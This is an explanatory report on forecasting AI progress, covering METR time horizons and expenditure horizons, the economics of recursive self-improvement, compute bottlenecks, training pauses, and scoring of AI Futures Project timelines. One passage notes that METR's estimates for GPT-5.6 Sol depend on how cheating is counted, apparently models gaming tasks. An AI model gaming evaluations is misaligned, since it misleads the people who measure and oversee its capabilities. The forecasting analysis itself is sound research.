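Models can also succeed at longer tasks by using more compute while they work, for example to reason for longer or run more experiments. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples, as Kwa and colleagues noted. METR's time horizon measure has no fixed budget per task, so some of its growth could come from higher spending. That spending makes economic sense only until the model costs as much as paying a person to do the same work.

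METR (2026) proposed measuring that limit by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent improve something, such as the speed of a program, by the same amount. Agents usually achieve more than people with a small budget, but their progress flattens sooner.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose contributors have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR used interviews and an AI judge's estimates to put the human labor needed for a further 1% speedup at about 16 hours, or $2,500. It then started six models from a record set in March 2026, giving each up to $10,000 for AI use and computing time.

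GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, which gives them a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Each gain is equivalent to one or two human contributions, and the project's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of it. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the project.

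The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the human cost by a factor of 2.5 shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. The $14,400 figure is above the spending limit, so it also depends on extending the curve past that limit. The speedups are better evidence of what the agents could do.

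For the stronger models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speedup. Steady progress from this source therefore requires exponentially growing budgets, until a person becomes cheaper. Better models can move that point, and METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If agents' returns eventually no longer diminished faster than people's, the curves for agents and people might never cross. METR points out that if this happened throughout AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

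### The research feedback loop

Better models can help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to still better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this loop must be to sustain itself. They measure its strength with elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

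Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the capability of AI models. A higher A affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it raises C, which makes AI more useful in research. The total effect is

E = (direct effect of A) + (effect of C on research × effect of A on C)

With compute and the number of researchers fixed, A's percentage growth rate rises over time if E is above 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if E is 1, and falls if E is below 1.

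Suppose a 1% rise in A directly increases the rate of new improvements by 0.6%, and help from better AI adds 0.3%. The total is 0.9%, which is less than 1%, so the growth rate of A gradually falls. If AI's contribution rises to 0.5%, the total is 1.1% and growth accelerates without further outside help. Even at 0.9%, AI speeds up progress, and growing compute and staff can keep it fast. METR's finding that AI use explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration therefore doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself.

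Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the threshold is a 15% rise in research productivity per ECI point. Based on the speedups that AI engineers report, the actual rise has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, productivity would grow 3.6-fold a year at 9% per point and eightfold at 15%.

Other data could easily change this estimate. In the surveys of Anthropic employees discussed earlier, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If the models improved at the frontier's pace, gaining 8.75 points in that time, the return was 14% per point, just below the threshold. The second survey covered an unusually strong model, so the true gain in points was probably larger and the return lower. Engineers' speed is also only one part of research productivity. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose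 first draft.

### What could stop the loop

A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the loop if extra AI researchers can't make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which is high when one can easily replace the other and zero when the two are needed in fixed proportions. Tadepalli reports estimates of 2.58 when all research compute is counted, which means labour can easily replace compute, and about zero when only frontier-scale experiments are counted, which means it can hardly do so at all. Whether a compute shortage would stop the loop therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

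In an October 2026 model that leaves out compute for experiments, Tadepalli examines whether AI labour could sustain the loop. The loop needs two kinds of progress. Models must become capable of more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. They must also need less compute to run, because a fixed stock of chips will have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses each as a ratio that must exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

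Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure only reflects the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs and is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is the more useful result. The rate of efficiency progress is also the most uncertain input, with published estimates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

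Time can also be a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, growth could still be faster than exponential, but only a limited number of generations could be completed by any given date.

AI-assisted research can't explain most of the time-horizon trend, which began years before AI systems could contribute much to research. It is a more plausible explanation for the recent acceleration. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and METR's 2026 estimates are near or within that range. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become much better at optimising AI training without improving as quickly at other work.

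### Three kinds of plateau

If a capability curve flattens, the test may have reached its limit, a source of growth may have run out, or a company may have chosen to stop.

| Cause | Results on harder tests | Compute and research | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated test | Keep improving | Keep growing | Scores stay close to the maximum |
| Exhausted driver | Slow down too | One input stops growing or stops helping | Growth stays slow unless another driver replaces it |
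| Decision to pause | No new models to test | Chips sit idle or do other work | Growth resumes when the pause ends |

Saturation is the easiest to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, as saturated, with scores of 99.9% and 98% respectively. But Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, so the benchmark is saturated only with the other harness. An analyst should keep the harness fixed and check whether a harder test still separates the models.

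If one driver of progress is exhausted, progress should slow on several unsaturated tests at once. Researchers could identify which driver it is by varying one at a time. They could run old models with new tools to measure the effect of tools, run one model with several budgets to measure the returns to spending, and train models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute to measure the effect of compute. If horizons still grow with compute at the old rate but companies have stopped adding compute, the cause is a shortage. If companies keep adding compute but horizons no longer grow, the returns to compute have fallen.

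A pause in training can leave all these relationships intact. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it announced a broader pause in September. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a two-week delay would leave it only 7% below trend, a gap far too small to see in METR's estimates. A six-month delay would leave it below trend by a factor of 2.6. If work then resumed at the old pace, the trend line would shift later but keep its slope. The gap could also close if researchers kept improving algorithms during the pause.

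Outsiders can't tell from release dates alone whether a company paused training or withheld a finished model. They would need to know when training started, stopped and resumed, and how unreleased models scored. To tell a pause from a slowdown that occurred because a driver of growth ran out, they would also need the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish. These include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company, how research spending is divided among staff, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

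## Extrapolating a trend and scoring the forecast

A forecaster can estimate when a trend will reach a target by multiplying its doubling time by the number of doublings left. Defining the target and estimating how far off the date could be take more care. The forecaster should also decide, before the outcome is known, how to score the forecast.

### Choosing a target that someone can check

The forecast "AI will do month-long tasks by 2027" could turn out true for one kind of task or success rate and false for another. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research expects a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. He expects the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days.

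A better target is the release date of the first public model for which METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours, or one working month. The starting value comes from METR's January 2026 suite, which can't measure horizons that long, so the forecast should specify which later suite will be used to score it.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. The number of doublings from there to the target is

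log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

Multiplying by METR's doubling times for its three windows gives the middle column of dates below. The other columns give the dates if the true starting value was twice or half the estimate.

| Doubling time | Start at 24 hours | Start at 12 hours | Start at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 131 days | February 2027 | June 2027 | October 2027 |
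| 196 days | August 2027 | February 2028 | September 2028 |

A factor-of-two error in the starting value always moves the date by one doubling time, here three to six and a half months, while the choice of window moves it by 13 months.

METR's November update allows an early check. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the horizon doubled every 121 days after Opus 4.6. The 131-day trend came closest, predicting 36 hours for that date, while the other two predicted 62 and 25. But if Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes, as METR's shared-slope fit suggests, the doubling time was 93 days and the fastest trend fits best. METR would have to measure both models on the same suite to determine which trend is closer.

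### Prediction intervals and other shapes

A forecast for a single new model needs a prediction interval. For a model released at date t, the interval for log₂ of its horizon is

ŷ ± q · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here ŷ is the line's value at t, n is the number of models in the fit, and s is their typical distance from the line. For a 95% interval, q is about 2 with many models, but 2.8 with six and 3.2 with five. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own scatter, and the last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data.

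The six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 give these forecasts for a model released on 31 December 2026:

| Fit | Forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4 | 30 hours | 12 to 75 hours |
| Without GPT-4 | 62 hours | 9 to 427 hours |

A 40-hour horizon falls comfortably inside both intervals, so it can't show which fit was better. The second interval is so wide that almost any result would have fallen inside it. (Epoch AI's forecast of when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's had the same weakness.)

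To allow for other growth rates and curve shapes, an analyst can give each scenario a weight, calculate the chance of reaching the target under each, and add up the weighted chances. The weights below are invented, and the starting value has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of 12 hours.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of 167 hours by mid-2027 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 30% | 100% | 100% |
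| Doubling every 131 days | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| Doubling every 196 days | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Plateau below 167 hours | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | 100% | 53% | 76% |

The combined chance never rises above 90%, however far ahead the analyst looks, because the analyst has put some weight on a plateau. Past data provide little evidence about how large that weight should be, so the analyst should state it in the forecast.

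### Settling the scoring rule in advance

Errors in forecasts of a single number are easiest to compare in doublings, as log₂(actual/forecast). Probabilities need a different rule, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The 76% above would score 0.06 if a model reaches 167 hours by the end of 2027 and 0.58 if none does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

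The rule also has to cover outcomes that are hard to score. METR might publish only a lower bound, or estimates that depend on how it counts cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company might pause training. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This sensibly separates technology from politics, but after a long pause nobody could tell whether such a forecast had been right.

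### From a time horizon to an automated coder

A horizon forecast predicts a test result. Forecasting a real event also requires assuming how long the horizon must be for that event to happen. One such event is the arrival of the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

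In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Based on measurements of the trend, both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, which is a judgement about what the measurements mean.

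The best 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, which allows a rough estimate of each change's effect. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about nine months at the old pace. The remaining 10.4 doublings each take 1.5 months less, which saves another 16 months. The total is roughly two years, more than the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median moved, partly because the group's model already assumed that later doublings would take less time.

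In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project update, Lifland started from Kokotajlo's settings and changed them to his own one at a time. The middle column shows the delay if every doubling took equally long.

| Change | Constant doubling time | AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months | 5 months | 4 months (June to October 2028) |
| Required horizon from 1 to 125 years | 31 months | 14 months (October 2028 to December 2029) |

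The two forecasters disagree by a factor of 125 about the required horizon, but this moves the date by only 14 months, because each of those seven doublings takes about two months in the model. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the automated coder would arrive in late 2032 under Lifland's requirement. The assumed acceleration therefore affects the date more than the half-month difference in doubling time does.

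The milestone is also hard to score. Readers objected that no company will ever face the choice in the definition, so people could disagree about whether the automated coder had arrived. The group accepted the criticism but knew of no better definition.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift minus 1, the added speed that AI gives engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the added speed, and a required uplift of 20x. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

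Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x delays this date by less than four months, so the choice of requirement matters much less than it did for horizons. The starting value matters more. The date is September 2027 if uplift was already 4x, as Anthropic's employees reported in April, but spring 2030 if it was 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

A third method uses revenue, and all three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he takes as some reason for confidence. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Similar dates from separate teams would be stronger evidence.

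### Forecasts of the time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

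That was already above the public's median and about 10% below the other two medians, with more than seven months left. The institute made this comparison using METR's measurement on the same task suite as the baseline. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every 216 days from the survey's start, slower than even METR's trend since 2019. At 131 days per doubling, the record would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

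The longer-range answers implied a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave even odds of an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 is 1.2 doublings in three to four years, or one every two and a half years or more. Extended from Mythos Preview's release in April 2026, the 196-day trend reaches 8 hours by the end of 2026. Medians from two separate questions may not describe any one person's view, but the experts evidently didn't extrapolate METR's trend.

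METR changed its tasks in November, so the final score depends on which task suite the question resolves on. If it resolves on the old suite, later models may never get a reliable value. If it resolves on the new one, part of any forecast error comes from the new tasks.

Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, before she had seen Opus 4.6. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and she thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

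If the figure of one working week reported in November is right, the result so far is exactly at Cotra's original 80th percentile. Her January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and her March guess is at least 1.3 doublings too high, though about a month of the year remained when METR published. This score is provisional because it compares a forecast about the old suite with a third-hand figure from the new one. Still, it suggests that she raised her forecast too much in response to one very imprecise estimate.

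### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes dated predictions about the automation of AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the same group published in early 2026, concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the group put the pace at 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

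Progress didn't necessarily speed up between the two gradings. The group dropped old predictions from the second one, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and one of these was among the worst misses. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Leaving out such a miss raises the average even if nothing else changes. The averaging method matters too, since the first grading would have come to 75 or 84% if every prediction had counted equally instead of every category. The group weighted categories equally because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

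The first grading scored time horizons at 104% when it compared METR's results with a typical run of the group's 2025 model, and at 66% when it compared them with a curve the group had published by mistake. Both scores allow for METR's change of suite in January. But the typical run accelerates, reaching an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* extrapolates nine hours from benchmark trends, which would be nearly four doublings short, and success rates on real research work inside OpenAI and Google are lower still. Actual progress can therefore keep up with an accelerating scenario in the first year and fall far behind it in the second.

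Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario projected $55 billion a year for the leading company in 2026, and Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion by the end of October. An average pace of 75% doesn't show how much the measures differed.

Even so, Kokotajlo used the average to adjust his dates. A pace of 75% put the automated coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% put it in early 2028, so a disagreement over grading moves the date by about half a year.

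### The November revision

The forecast changed again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

Either the August model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high. The group blames the model, but METR judged that the total acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x. The same share of 1.3x is only 1.2x, which is within the range of 1.15x to 1.3x that thezvi says Greenblatt had expected for the year.

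All the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Unlike the automated coder, it must be able to replace a company's researchers and not just its programmers. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The dates vary by method. Extrapolating employees' reported uplift gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 across the simulations that match the 1.7x estimate. The date is later if those simulations must also match a 1.2x speed-up in May, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than the growth in most simulations that reach 1.7x.
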